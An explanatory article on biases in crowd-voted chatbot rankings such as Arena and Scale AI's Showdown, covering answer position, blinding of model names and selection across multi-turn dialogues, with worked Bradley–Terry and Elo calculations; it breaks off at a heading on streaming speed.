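# Sampling bias in head-to-head comparisons of chatbots: answer position, streaming speed and conversation length

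## How people compare two chatbots and where bias enters

In a head-to-head comparison of chatbots, a person called a rater sees two models' answers to the same message and picks one or declares a tie. Raters may be paid workers or ordinary users of a free website. AI developers and independent organisations rely on these votes because much of what people ask a chatbot for (a poem, a travel plan, advice on a difficult letter) has no answer key. A statistical model turns many votes into a score for each chatbot, and the scores are used to produce a public ranking.

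Besides the text of the answers, the side of the screen an answer is on, the speed at which it appears and any clue to which chatbot wrote it can influence a vote. When a conversation includes several comparisons, the result of an early one can affect later ones. Conversations long enough to include a second comparison are also not a random sample of all conversations.

One of the most cited rankings of this kind comes from Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at UC Berkeley. In the launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group behind the site, ranked nine models using 4,700 votes from the first week. The site was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. In June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million visitors a month in *$100M in eight months*. Users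 had no chance to vote in many of those conversations, because the site also lets people chat with a single model.

### One comparison from start to finish

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in its early form. A visitor types a message of their own choosing. Software picks two models, favouring pairs of similar strength because their order is the hardest to settle, and sends the message to both. The two answers appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor votes for one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same two models until one seems better. After the vote, the site reveals the names and adds the vote to the ranking data.

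Blinding means hiding which model wrote which answer until the rater has made a judgement. Chatbot Arena enforced this from early on by counting only votes cast while the names were hidden, and by using a keyword filter to discard conversations that named a model or company, such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on some 50 models, with roughly 8,000 votes per model. English accounted for 77% of the conversations. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply or replies to it, so most votes were based on a single exchange.

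To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly drew 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and asked graduate students to judge them again, blind and with access to a search engine. The crowd agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. This is decent evidence that crowd votes carry information about the answers, but weak evidence against a small systematic bias. Raters preferred GPT-4-Turbo by wide margins anyway, and a bias of two or three percentage points would not show up in a sample of that size.

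The steps are much the same today, except for how many votes one dialogue can supply. In 2023, the site revealed the models' names after the first vote and did not count later votes in that chat, so a dialogue could add at most one vote to the ranking. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site now draws two new anonymous models after each vote, even if the user stays in the same chat, so one dialogue can add several votes.

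### From votes to scores

Most rankings of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give a chance of one half, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same number to every strength changes nothing. Software looks for the strengths that would make the actual votes most probable. In an update of December 2023, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, so the "chance of winning" is strictly an expected share of the points, with half a point for each tie.

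Raw strengths are small numbers that few people can read at a glance, so publishers convert them to the scale of the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. On that scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The conversion is

Elo-scale score = (400 / ln 10) × strength + constant

where 400 / ln 10 is about 173.7. The constant is a matter of taste: *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, sets the average model at 1500, while Arena adds 1000. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the rescaling "purely cosmetic", because it leaves every predicted probability as it was.

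A model with a 100-point lead has about a 64% chance of winning, so its opponent still wins more than a third of the time. Dividing the lead by 173.7 gives a difference in strength of 0.576, and 1/(1 + e^−0.576) is 0.64. A lead of 50 points gives 57%, and one of 400 points gives 91%.

Leads on real leaderboards are often much smaller than 100 points. In the December 2023 update from LMSYS, five models had scores between 1102 and 1118, and the best of those five would beat the worst about 52% of the time. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early May only 50 points separated the first model on Arena's site from the fiftieth. When models are this close, anything that shifts votes by two percentage points can reorder much of the list.

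The same December update moved the site from the Elo method to Bradley–Terry. The Elo method adjusts both players' ratings after every game, so recent games weigh more, which suits chess players who improve or decline. A fixed version of a chatbot does neither, and LMSYS had every vote, so it could fit them all at once and ignore their order. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Arena still does this, and only the range of its scores comes from Elo. Ignoring order is harmless when each vote comes from a separate dialogue, but it is a stronger assumption when two votes come from the same one.

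### What a ranking estimates, and why more votes do not remove bias

Chiang and colleagues aim to estimate the strengths that best fit a population of comparisons in which every pair of models is equally common. Since the site draws some pairs more often than others, they give votes on rare pairs more weight. This makes sense even if the Bradley–Terry formula is not exactly true, because the scores are then the best summary possible under that formula.

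This definition leaves open whose messages and whose judgements make up the population. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Moondra and colleagues refitted the ranking on votes grouped by language family, and found that Grok-4, among the top five of 52 models overall, came last on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on the French government's own arena, describes that arena's leaderboard as indicative because the prompts, the users and their decision to take part all shape it. These are serious limits on what a ranking means. A ranking can also misrepresent even the preferences of the people who vote, if something other than their opinion of the answers affects the votes, or if the votes come from an unrepresentative set of their dialogues.

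A score contains random error, which shrinks as votes accumulate, and bias, which does not. Suppose, ignoring ties, that two models are equally good, so votes should split evenly, but some feature of the site adds two percentage points to the first model's share. With 400 votes, chance alone moves the observed share by up to about 5 points either way (a 95% interval), which is enough to hide the two extra points. With 10,000 votes the interval shrinks to about 1 point either way, and with a million to 0.1. Random error falls with the square root of the number of votes because accidents in one direction offset accidents in the other. The bias always pushes the same way, so nothing offsets it. The first model's share settles at 52%, and the ranking shows a false lead of 14 Elo points with a very narrow interval around it.

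Survey statisticians call this the big data paradox, after a 2018 paper by Xiao-Li Meng, who summarized it as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) works through the algebra for election polls. If willingness to respond is related to the answer, and the poll reaches a fixed fraction of the population, the error relative to the poll's own margin of error grows with the square root of the sample size. The numbers above follow the same pattern, with a false lead of less than one standard error at 400 votes, four at 10,000 and forty at a million.

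*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccination in India in 2021 with the official count of first doses. An online survey with a typical sample of 25,000 was off by 37% on average, and a designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14%. The larger survey was less accurate but had narrower confidence intervals.

The confidence intervals published with chatbot rankings cover only random error. Since November 2025, Arena has printed a "rank spread" beside each model, running from the best to the worst rank that these intervals allow. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The spread helps readers avoid reading too much into a three-point lead based on few votes, but it does not account for a bias shared by every vote, because it is calculated from the same intervals.

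### Two families of bias

Some biases act within a single comparison, so they can affect even a person's first vote. A rater may favour the answer on the left, or the one that comes first. A rater who recognises or guesses a model's maker may vote on reputation. Speed can also influence the vote, because most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text piece by piece as the model writes it, and one answer may finish well before the other. These biases distort a ranking most when they consistently help or hurt particular models. A slow model is slow in nearly every comparison, whereas a preference for the left favours a model only if it appears there more often than its rivals.

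Length and formatting are less clearly sources of bias than the side of the screen, because they are part of the answer, and a vote for a well-laid-out answer may be an honest opinion of it. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) adjusted the French arena's ranking for the length, layout and vocabulary of the answers. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten ranks or more, but the new ranking did not match outside tests of capability any better.

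In the second family of biases, one comparison affects later ones in the same dialogue. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a setup where this can happen. People chat with a model of their choice, and the software occasionally offers them a blind comparison between that model's next answer and an opponent's. The winning answer stays in the dialogue, and more comparisons may follow. Scale AI, which runs the ranking, includes a term in its statistical model for any effect of a model already being part of the conversation.

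When one dialogue contains several comparisons, bias can enter in two ways. The first is carry-over, the effect of an earlier comparison's outcome on a later one. If the first winner wrote a long answer full of headings, the next two models may both receive that answer as context, and the rater has by then grown used to its style. The second is selection, which can arise because a second comparison requires continuation (the user sending another message after reading an answer), and people may well continue more often after some answers than after others.

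Each vote is based on a sample of two models and a context, which is everything that comes before the answers being judged. In the first comparison of a conversation, the user wrote the context before seeing any answer, so no model can have influenced it. In the second, the context includes an earlier answer that the previous vote helped select, and it exists only because the user continued the conversation. The contexts in which models are compared therefore depend on earlier results, which is a form of sampling bias.

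An invented example illustrates the size of this bias. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons that follow a good answer and 40% of those that follow a poor one, again ignoring ties, and that good and poor first answers are equally common. If every dialogue went on to a second comparison, A and B would each win half of the second comparisons. But if users continue after 60% of the good answers and 20% of the poor ones, three quarters of the second comparisons follow a good answer. A then wins 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% of them, a lead of about 35 Elo points. This happens even though every rater judges each pair of answers fairly, and perfect blinding would not change the result.

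The example also shows that selection biases the comparison between the two models only if whether a conversation continues depends on what happened earlier in it, and the balance between A and B differs from one kind of context to another. The Chatbot Arena data of 2024 had one counted vote per dialogue, so votes could not influence one another in this way. Arena's present rules and Scale AI's design both allow such influence.

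## Randomising which answer appears on which side

Head-to-head comparisons show two answers side by side or one above the other, and raters treat the two positions differently. An easy remedy is to have software assign the positions at random. This stops position from favouring a particular model, but position still influences votes, and where that influence is strong, the ranking is much less informative.

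### Why the side matters

Most people read one answer before the other. They may judge the second against the first, which psychologists call anchoring, or stop reading because the first is good enough. But the second is fresher in memory when they vote, so theory alone is not enough to tell which position has the advantage. In taste tests, too, people may prefer a sample simply because they tried it first, according to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Some paid raters also click the same side every time to finish quickly.

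Telling raters to ignore position probably does little, because people tend not to know that it affects them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people explained their choice by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings.

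### What a fair draw does to the win rate

Suppose A's true lead over B is 0.4 in log-odds. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model measures differences in strength.) Without any position effect, and ignoring ties throughout, A wins 59.9% of comparisons. Now let the left side add 0.3 to the log-odds of whichever answer is there. Sports statisticians treat home advantage the same way, as *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) explains, and a ranking model can include such a term. A's chances become

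P(A wins from the left) = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.4 + 0.3))) = 66.82%

P(A wins from the right) = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.4 − 0.3))) = 52.50%

If A is on the left in 80% of comparisons, it wins 0.8 × 66.82% + 0.2 × 52.50% = 64.0% of them. Its Elo lead grows from 69 points to 100, though its answers are the same. If A is equally likely to appear on either side, it wins 59.7%. This is slightly below the true figure because being on the left raises A's win rate by 6.95 percentage points, while being on the right lowers it by 7.37.

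A stronger position effect makes this loss much larger. If the left side adds 2.0, A wins 91.7% of the time from the left and only 16.8% from the right. Assigning sides at random with equal probability then gives A an average win rate of 54.2%.

| Left side adds | A on the left | A's win rate | Apparent lead (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any share | 59.9% | 69 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 64.0% | 100 |
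| 0.3 | 50% | 59.7% | 68 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 76.7% | 207 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 54.2% | 30 |

A still comes out ahead under a fair draw, as the better model always will if the left side helps every model equally. But its measured lead is less than half its true lead, and it takes about five times as many votes to distinguish 54.2% from an even split as it does to distinguish 59.7%. For two models of similar strength, a fair draw multiplies the true lead by about 4s(1 − s), where s is the share of comparisons the favoured side wins when the models are equal. An addition of 0.3 gives s = 57% and leaves 98% of the lead, while an addition of 2.0 gives s = 88% and leaves 42%.

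When sides are assigned at random, raters who always click one side also shrink the gap, because they pick each chatbot about half the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes that an automated judge that always picks the first text scores 0.5 on any comparison. If a tenth of raters always click left and the others have no side preference, a fair draw lowers A's 59.9% to 58.9%. Putting A on the left 80% of the time would instead raise it to 61.9%.

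*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes what can happen when the order of replies isn't randomised. An automated evaluator scored 94.9% in a test that always put the preferred reply first, but it picked whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs, so the test had mostly measured order. The paper adds that randomising the order balances this bias towards the first reply across examples but doesn't remove it from each score. Likewise, randomising the order protects an average over many human votes, but position may still decide any single vote.

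### How large the effect is in practice

*Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, AAAI 2023) reports an experiment at Amazon with small chatbots built on GPT-2. Paid workers chatted for at least ten turns, and at each turn the system offered them two answers in random order. Workers selected the first answer in 55% of turns and the second in 49%. These add up to more than 100% because two of the three versions of the task let workers select both answers or neither, and they chose both more often than neither. When the system offered four answers, workers selected each of the first two 34–35% of the time and each of the last two 28% of the time.

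Liu and colleagues had already removed dialogues in which a worker followed a fixed pattern, such as always choosing the first answer. The gap therefore comes from workers who varied their choices, and unfiltered votes might well show a larger one. They conclude that anchoring can contribute about 6 points to a difference in win rates, and advise looking only for larger differences between models. That seems more cautious than necessary, because a model would gain the 6 points by always appearing first, which random order prevents.

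A more recent experiment found a mild preference for the rightmost position. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four anonymous models at once, in four panels whose order the software randomised. If position had no effect, each one would be ranked best about 25% of the time. From left to right, people ranked the four positions best in 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6% of trials, and only the rightmost differed significantly from the leftmost. *PRISM-X* links this to how readers of left-to-right languages move their attention across a screen.

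They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, again in random order. When the simulated raters judged transcripts of the human conversations, they ranked the first conversation best in 33.8% of trials and the last in 15.0%. When the simulated raters held the conversations themselves, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. A simulated rater receives the conversations as one long text, so "first" means earliest in that text. The position effect is much larger in simulated raters than in humans and in the opposite direction, so they are a poor guide to how much position matters to people.

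Human votes in another dataset also favour the second answer, though it is less clear that position is the cause. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that paid annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Most of the gap came from "slightly better" verdicts (18.5% against 14.8%), where a small bias should matter most. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, and the annotators' separate helpfulness scores favour Response 2 by a similar margin. Randomising the order of the responses and recording it would have made it possible to tell the two explanations apart.

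If position explains the lean toward the second answer in HelpSteer2-Preference, a model that always came second would score about 23 Elo points higher than an equally good rival that always came first. That is more than the spread of the five closely matched models in LMSYS's December 2023 ranking. If each model is randomly assigned to come first or second with equal probability, an effect of this size makes the measured differences between models less than 1% smaller than the true ones.

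*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that in data with randomised positions, humans preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. This is evidence about whether raters favour one position only if the recorded order is the one they saw. Shuffling the order after the votes are collected produces an even split however strongly the raters favoured one side.

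By far the largest position effect comes from code completion. Copilot Arena, an extension for a popular code editor, shows programmers two suggested continuations of their code, one above the other. Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) randomised the order and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, who picked the top completion 86% of the time.

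An obvious possible explanation is that Tab, which accepts the top completion, is the easier keystroke. Chi and colleagues doubt that users pressed it by reflex, because the median user took 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 to accept the bottom one. Six seconds does seem too long for a reflex, but it is about right for a programmer who reads the top completion, finds it good enough and carries on working. Decision times also fit this account, since users who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were similar, as people do when they compare closely, while users who chose the top one did not.

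Layout is probably a large part of why this effect is so much stronger than the others. A vertical stack gives the two completions a reading order, and accepting the second takes an extra key press. In a chat arena, the two answers appear side by side, equally visible, and their buttons are equally easy to press. Visitors to a chat arena also expect to compare answers, while programmers mainly want to get on with their code. None of these experiments changed only the layout, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

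Copilot Arena's ranking relies only on the random draw and has no term for position. The best and worst of its ten models are only 0.22 apart in log-odds, so the best would beat the worst about 55% of the time. The models may really be that close, but with s = 86% the rule above gives a factor of 0.48, so the true lead could be about twice as large, equivalent to a win rate of 61%. If the 86% instead came from people who never looked at the bottom completion, the factor would be 0.28 and the true lead even larger.

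### Ways of assigning the sides

The simplest method is to assign the sides at random, independently for each comparison. Wu did this in an experiment with 50 paid raters, redrawing the sides for each of the 20 pairs a rater saw. Independent draws balance the sides only on average, so in 100 comparisons A could easily be on the left 40 times or 60 times. With a left-side addition of 0.3, such an imbalance moves A's win rate by about 1.4 points. This is small compared with the random variation of 10 points either way in a sample of 100, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. The usual confidence interval already covers it because the sides are drawn independently for each vote.

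Even with random ordering, chance can spoil a measurement in a small sample. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models and people judge persuasion, randomised the order of the two options, but the correct option still came second in most of the items that its human annotators saw. A preference for the second option could therefore mean that the annotators were right, or that they favoured that position.

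Exact balancing rules this out by putting each model on the left in half of its comparisons with a given rival. Software can do this by shuffling a list with equal numbers of lefts and rights. Strict alternation would also balance the sides, but a rater might spot the pattern. For more than two items, the usual tool is a Latin square, a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column, so each takes every position equally often. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used one to order the material for 47 raters, who scored answers one at a time.

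Exact balancing helps more when the position effect is larger. For two equal models, it multiplies the width of the confidence interval by the square root of 4s(1 − s), where s is the share of votes that go to the favoured position, provided the analysis accounts for which side each answer appeared on. At s = 53%, the interval narrows by less than 1%, so few arenas would find balancing worthwhile. At Copilot Arena's 86%, the interval would be 31% narrower for the same number of votes.

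Another method, which needs twice as many ratings, is to show each pair twice, once in each order. The human part of *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used 15 pairs of answers per instruction and the same 15 reversed. Raters who choose by position will contradict themselves, so the contradictions show how common position bias is. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) calculates how often an automated judge's two verdicts should differ. If the judge picks the better answer with a fixed probability p in either order, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If it picks the first-shown answer with probability q regardless of content, they differ with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half. In that study, 55.4% of reversed pairs produced different winners, more than inconsistent judgement alone would explain.

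Averaging the two orders gives the same shrunken result as a fair draw, 54.2% in the example with an addition of 2.0. Pairs shown in both orders also allow a better estimate. If the two judgements are independent, the odds that A wins both times rather than B are

exp(0.4 + 2.0) × exp(0.4 − 2.0) = exp(0.8)

The position effect cancels, and A's true lead is half of 0.8. However, the estimate uses only the 22% of pairs that have the same winner twice. It also requires that being on the left helps every model equally. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) ran automated judges in both orders and found that being shown first was worth 8.6 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points between systems.

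Independence is the harder condition to meet with people. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, did not test its human annotators in both orders because they might remember the sentences or their earlier judgements. That concern is reasonable, although people may remember their choices less reliably than it implies. Wu's experiment sometimes showed raters the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain the choice. They objected in only 9% of those cases. The raters who didn't object had not necessarily forgotten, however, and some explanations still drew on the answer they had actually chosen. A more basic problem for a free website is that few visitors would judge the same two answers twice.

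When a dialogue includes several votes on the same two models, the software can assign sides at random for each vote or once for the whole dialogue. Assigning them once still gives both models an equal chance of the better side, but it leaves fewer random assignments to average over. A hundred dialogues with ten votes each supply 1,000 votes but only 100 assignments. With a left-side addition of 0.3, uneven sides can then shift the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 0.4 points for 1,000 separate assignments. When sides are assigned once per dialogue, an interval that treats the votes as independent will also be too narrow.

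When each model stays on one side throughout a dialogue, the greater risk is that the rater learns which side is better. Someone who has preferred the left answer three times may expect the fourth to be good before reading it, or may skim the right one. This expectation can favour the model that won earlier, so it does not cancel over many dialogues the way a general preference for the left does when each model appears there half the time.

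Liu and colleagues avoided this by reordering the answers at every turn. That is easy when the dialogue continues from one chosen answer, but when each model carries on its own conversation in its own panel, readers would lose the thread if the panels changed places. Kirk and colleagues therefore kept the panels in place during a conversation, asked for the final ranking only at the end, and randomised both the positions and the labels, such as "Model A", again before the next conversation. In the early data from LMSYS, each dialogue had only one vote, so randomising the sides for each dialogue also randomised them for each vote. Under Arena's present rules, a rater who has come to trust the left side may still favour it when comparing two new models, but if the site randomises the sides again, either model is equally likely to benefit.

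## Hiding which model wrote the answer

Randomising which side each answer appears on doesn't remove bias caused by model names. If raters like a model's name, that model has an advantage in every comparison, so sites hide the names from raters.

### What a name can do to a vote

Someone who pays for a chatbot may be loyal to it. Others expect a famous model to be right and read its answer more charitably without meaning to. A few people vote for a favourite on purpose. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concludes that rankings are vulnerable to this unless they have defences, and Chatbot Arena has since added some of them.

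Experiments show that labels affect how people judge text, although the labels tested were for human or AI authorship, not brands. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found that raters could not tell human from AI text in a blind test, yet labels changed their judgements. *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, from the Russian university HSE, describes an experiment with answers to real questions from sites such as Stack Overflow. Readers tended to prefer the AI answers when they didn't know who wrote them, and preferences shifted once they knew. Brands may well have a smaller effect, because people probably care less about which company made a chatbot than about whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

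### The basic procedure

A blinded site gives the answers neutral labels such as "Model A", reveals the names only after the vote, and discards votes from dialogues in which a model names itself. LMSYS used a keyword filter to find these dialogues on Chatbot Arena. Keyword filters are easy to run, but they make mistakes. A search for "Claude" alone also discards votes on questions about Claude Monet, and it misses answers that hint at the model's maker without using the name. Some models also name themselves more often than others, so they lose more votes.

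Leaked model names may not have distorted the ranking much. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in January 2026 the site began applying its leak detection and other filters more consistently to all votes, and the rankings barely changed. Models with few votes were more likely to change rank.

Hiding names doesn't stop people from voting carelessly or for the model they guess is their favourite, so sites also check the votes. An early test by LMSYS compared each vote with earlier votes on the same two models to measure how unusual it was, then combined the evidence across all of a user's votes. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. Such a test can catch someone who votes arbitrarily, but it would rarely detect mild loyalty to one brand, and it might flag an honest person with unusual tastes.

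Scale AI admits only verified users to its Showdown ranking and limits each to one account. In Voice Showdown, its ranking of voice models, users keep talking to the model they voted for. VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown* describes this as a deterrent to casual or dishonest voting. It should deter careless voters, but not fans who vote for their favorite brand, since they will be happy to keep talking to that brand's model.

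### Clues in the text and its sources

Software can often recognise which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, found that this remains true when models write in plain text, and even after another model has reworded or translated the answers. In their data, ChatGPT tended to give detailed explanations, while Claude tended to give short, direct answers.

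The usual way to hide which model wrote an answer is to make the answers look alike. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Khan, 2026) had AI models judge one another's answers. It asked for concise plain text and stripped out model-specific formatting where possible. Khan acknowledges that this may change how models express their answers. If a model explains things well with tables, a plain-text test doesn't measure what its users would get. A milder option is to show both answers in the same fonts and layout, which removes differences between the companies' apps but keeps each model's own headings and lists.

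Lists of sources are harder to disguise. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models that search the web, whose makers format citations in recognisable ways. The study randomly showed citations in either a standard format or the maker's own, and the format made no significant difference to votes. But a standard format still shows how many sources an answer has and which sites they come from. Users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with votes for an answer almost as strongly as supporting ones were. The number of citations can therefore affect a vote even if the rater doesn't know who made the model.

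The surest way to hide these clues is to remove the citations, as Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) did for the main analysis in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They asked 149 physicians to compare answers from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, and three general-purpose models. They randomly assigned the physicians, two to one, to see the text alone or with citations. The analysis with citations was secondary because the choice and style of sources could reveal the vendor. Software displayed both answers identically, and the statistician also did not know which model was which.

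In the text-only group, OpenEvidence's wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 24.7% of all its comparisons, including ties. The results were similar for physicians who saw citations, so any clues the citations gave about which model wrote the answer are unlikely to explain its lead.

With the citations removed, however, physicians in the text-only group had to rate source quality and verifiability using only the sources named in the text and their general impression. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8%, was on source quality, but this is weak evidence of whether its citations were good. Across both versions, physicians' agreement on verifiability was only slightly better than chance.

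Some models also show their reasoning before they answer, and the format may differ between makers, which could give raters a clue to the model's identity. Hiding the reasoning removes this clue, but raters can then no longer check how the model reached its answer. It also leaves a pause that can identify a slow model, unless the site delays the faster one and makes everyone wait.

### Changing the voice

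A familiar voice identifies a model within seconds. This matters in Voice Showdown, which Scale AI launched in March 2026, because each comparison is between the model a user is already talking to and another model. According to *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the software prevents recognition by replacing the user's selected voice with another from the same model's catalogue when it plays the current model's answer. It also gives both answers voices of the same gender, because gender can influence preferences regardless of what the models say.

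Scale AI's statistical term for the current model was close to zero in these comparisons. Gosai and colleagues take this as confirmation that changing the voice works. The result is consistent with that, but they don't report a comparison in which the current model kept its voice, so readers can't tell how much bias the change removed. A near-zero average could also result from loyal users and bored ones cancelling each other out.

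A model's voice can considerably affect how often it wins. In the launch announcement, also titled *Voice Showdown*, Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026) report that one model won 30 percentage points more often with its best voice than with its worst. If it won 65% and 35% of comparisons with those voices against the same opponents, ignoring ties, the gap would be about 215 Elo points. By comparison, all six models in the speech-to-speech ranking were within 140 points of one another.

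A model's score combines the votes for all its voices. Most users would presumably pick a voice they like and keep it, so a model with one excellent voice and several poor ones would serve them better than its score suggests. The rule also means a model with only one voice can never take part as the current model.

### How well people recognise models

Ordinary raters may not be able to identify a model even when software can. Software learns from thousands of labelled answers, while a rater sees only two and is usually trying to get something done. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, Sun and the other researchers were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell two models apart themselves, where guessing would give 50%. Most visitors to an arena have spent less time studying these differences and would probably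 do worse.

Heavy users may be better at recognizing which model wrote an answer. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked five frequent users to sort 300 articles into human and AI writing, and their majority vote was wrong only once. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news articles written by humans from those written by six models. Neither study tested whether people can tell models apart, but the contrast suggests that familiarity helps. Chatbot Arena's founders expected its users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, who are likely to be familiar with several models.

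A simple calculation shows how much partial recognition matters. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a tenth of raters vote for whichever answer they believe is A's. They identify it correctly with probability g, and everyone else splits evenly. Ignoring ties,

A's win rate = 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × g

When the names are shown, g is 100% and A wins 55%, a false lead of 35 Elo points. If the fans do as well as the Carnegie Mellon researchers, A wins 51% to 52%, a lead of 7 to 14 points. If they can only guess at random, the lead disappears. Even imperfect blinding therefore removes most of the bias, but the rest could still change the order of closely ranked models. Fans of B would shift the result the other way, so the bias depends on how many more fans one brand has than the other.

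### Testing whether blinding worked

The direct test of whether the models' identities are hidden is to ask raters which model wrote each answer and compare their success rate with chance. The question should come after the vote, because asking earlier would prompt people to look for clues. If the question offers the two correct names in random order, chance is 50%, and 1,000 guesses from different people are enough to estimate the success rate to within about 3 percentage points.

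When raters can name any model or maker, the chance rate depends on how often they guess each one:

chance rate = sum over makers of (share of guesses naming the maker × share of answers from that maker)

Suppose OpenAI wrote 40% of the answers and three other companies wrote 20% each. Raters who guess "OpenAI" 70% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time, will be right in 34% of cases even if they can't tell who wrote any of the answers. Comparing that with 25%, the success rate from guessing evenly among four companies, would wrongly suggest that the blinding had failed.

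Even success above the correct chance rate can be misleading. A rater who believes that A is the best model will credit it with the better answer, and if A really is better, that guess will often be right. It helps to look separately at comparisons that raters declared a tie, because quality gives them little basis for guessing. A site could also measure how much full knowledge of the names changes votes by showing them to a randomly chosen group and comparing its votes with those of the blinded group. The votes cast with names visible couldn't count towards the ranking.

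No published study appears to have asked raters in a blinded comparison of chatbots to guess which model wrote each answer. The clinical study comes closest to an indirect test, because Feng and colleagues analysed physicians with and without an OpenEvidence account separately. Both groups preferred OpenEvidence, but physicians without an account did so by a smaller margin. Recognition could explain the difference, but account holders may also have grown used to OpenEvidence's style, or signed up because they liked it. Physicians who have never used a tool are unlikely to recognise its answers, so their smaller preference is the safer estimate.

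Another possible test of brand loyalty is to see whether a model's score changes after its release under its real name. Arena lets companies try out unreleased models under codenames, so users don't officially learn who made them even after voting. A change in score might be due to brand loyalty, but the evidence would be weak because the voters and their questions can change at the same time.

### When the rater already knows one of the models

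In both of Scale AI's rankings, several answers from the current model may still be on the screen when a blind comparison begins. A user can then identify that model by noticing which of the two new answers resembles the earlier ones, without knowing how other brands write. Scale AI lets users decline a comparison only before any answer appears, so they can't back out after recognising a model.

Written answers can't be disguised in the way that changing the voice disguises spoken ones, because the style is part of the text. Even so, when people spoke to Voice Showdown and received written answers, Gosai and colleagues estimated the current model's advantage at 0.01 in log-odds, or about a quarter of a percentage point between equal models. When Arena inserted comparisons into ongoing chats, however, it found an advantage for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier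 turns, and it added a correction for this in May 2026. Neither result establishes whether raters recognise models. People tend to choose a chatbot because they like its answers, so they may prefer a similar answer on its merits.

Revealing names after each vote can also teach users to recognise models by their writing. Users who keep chatting in the same conversation, as Arena's *How It Works* suggests, have two labelled samples to learn from. Arena draws new models for the next vote, so users mainly carry over a sense of how each company's models write. Scale AI encourages users to switch to the winner, and the next comparison may well include a model whose name and style they have just learned.

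A site could withhold the names until the dialogue ends, but people who vote for free do so partly to find out which model they preferred. Counting only the first vote in each dialogue would discard many votes, and raters would still remember names from earlier dialogues. In Scale AI's text ranking, about 60% of participants had made three comparisons or fewer, so most had little practice there at matching answers to model names, though they also talk to named models elsewhere.

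## Matching the speed at which answers appear

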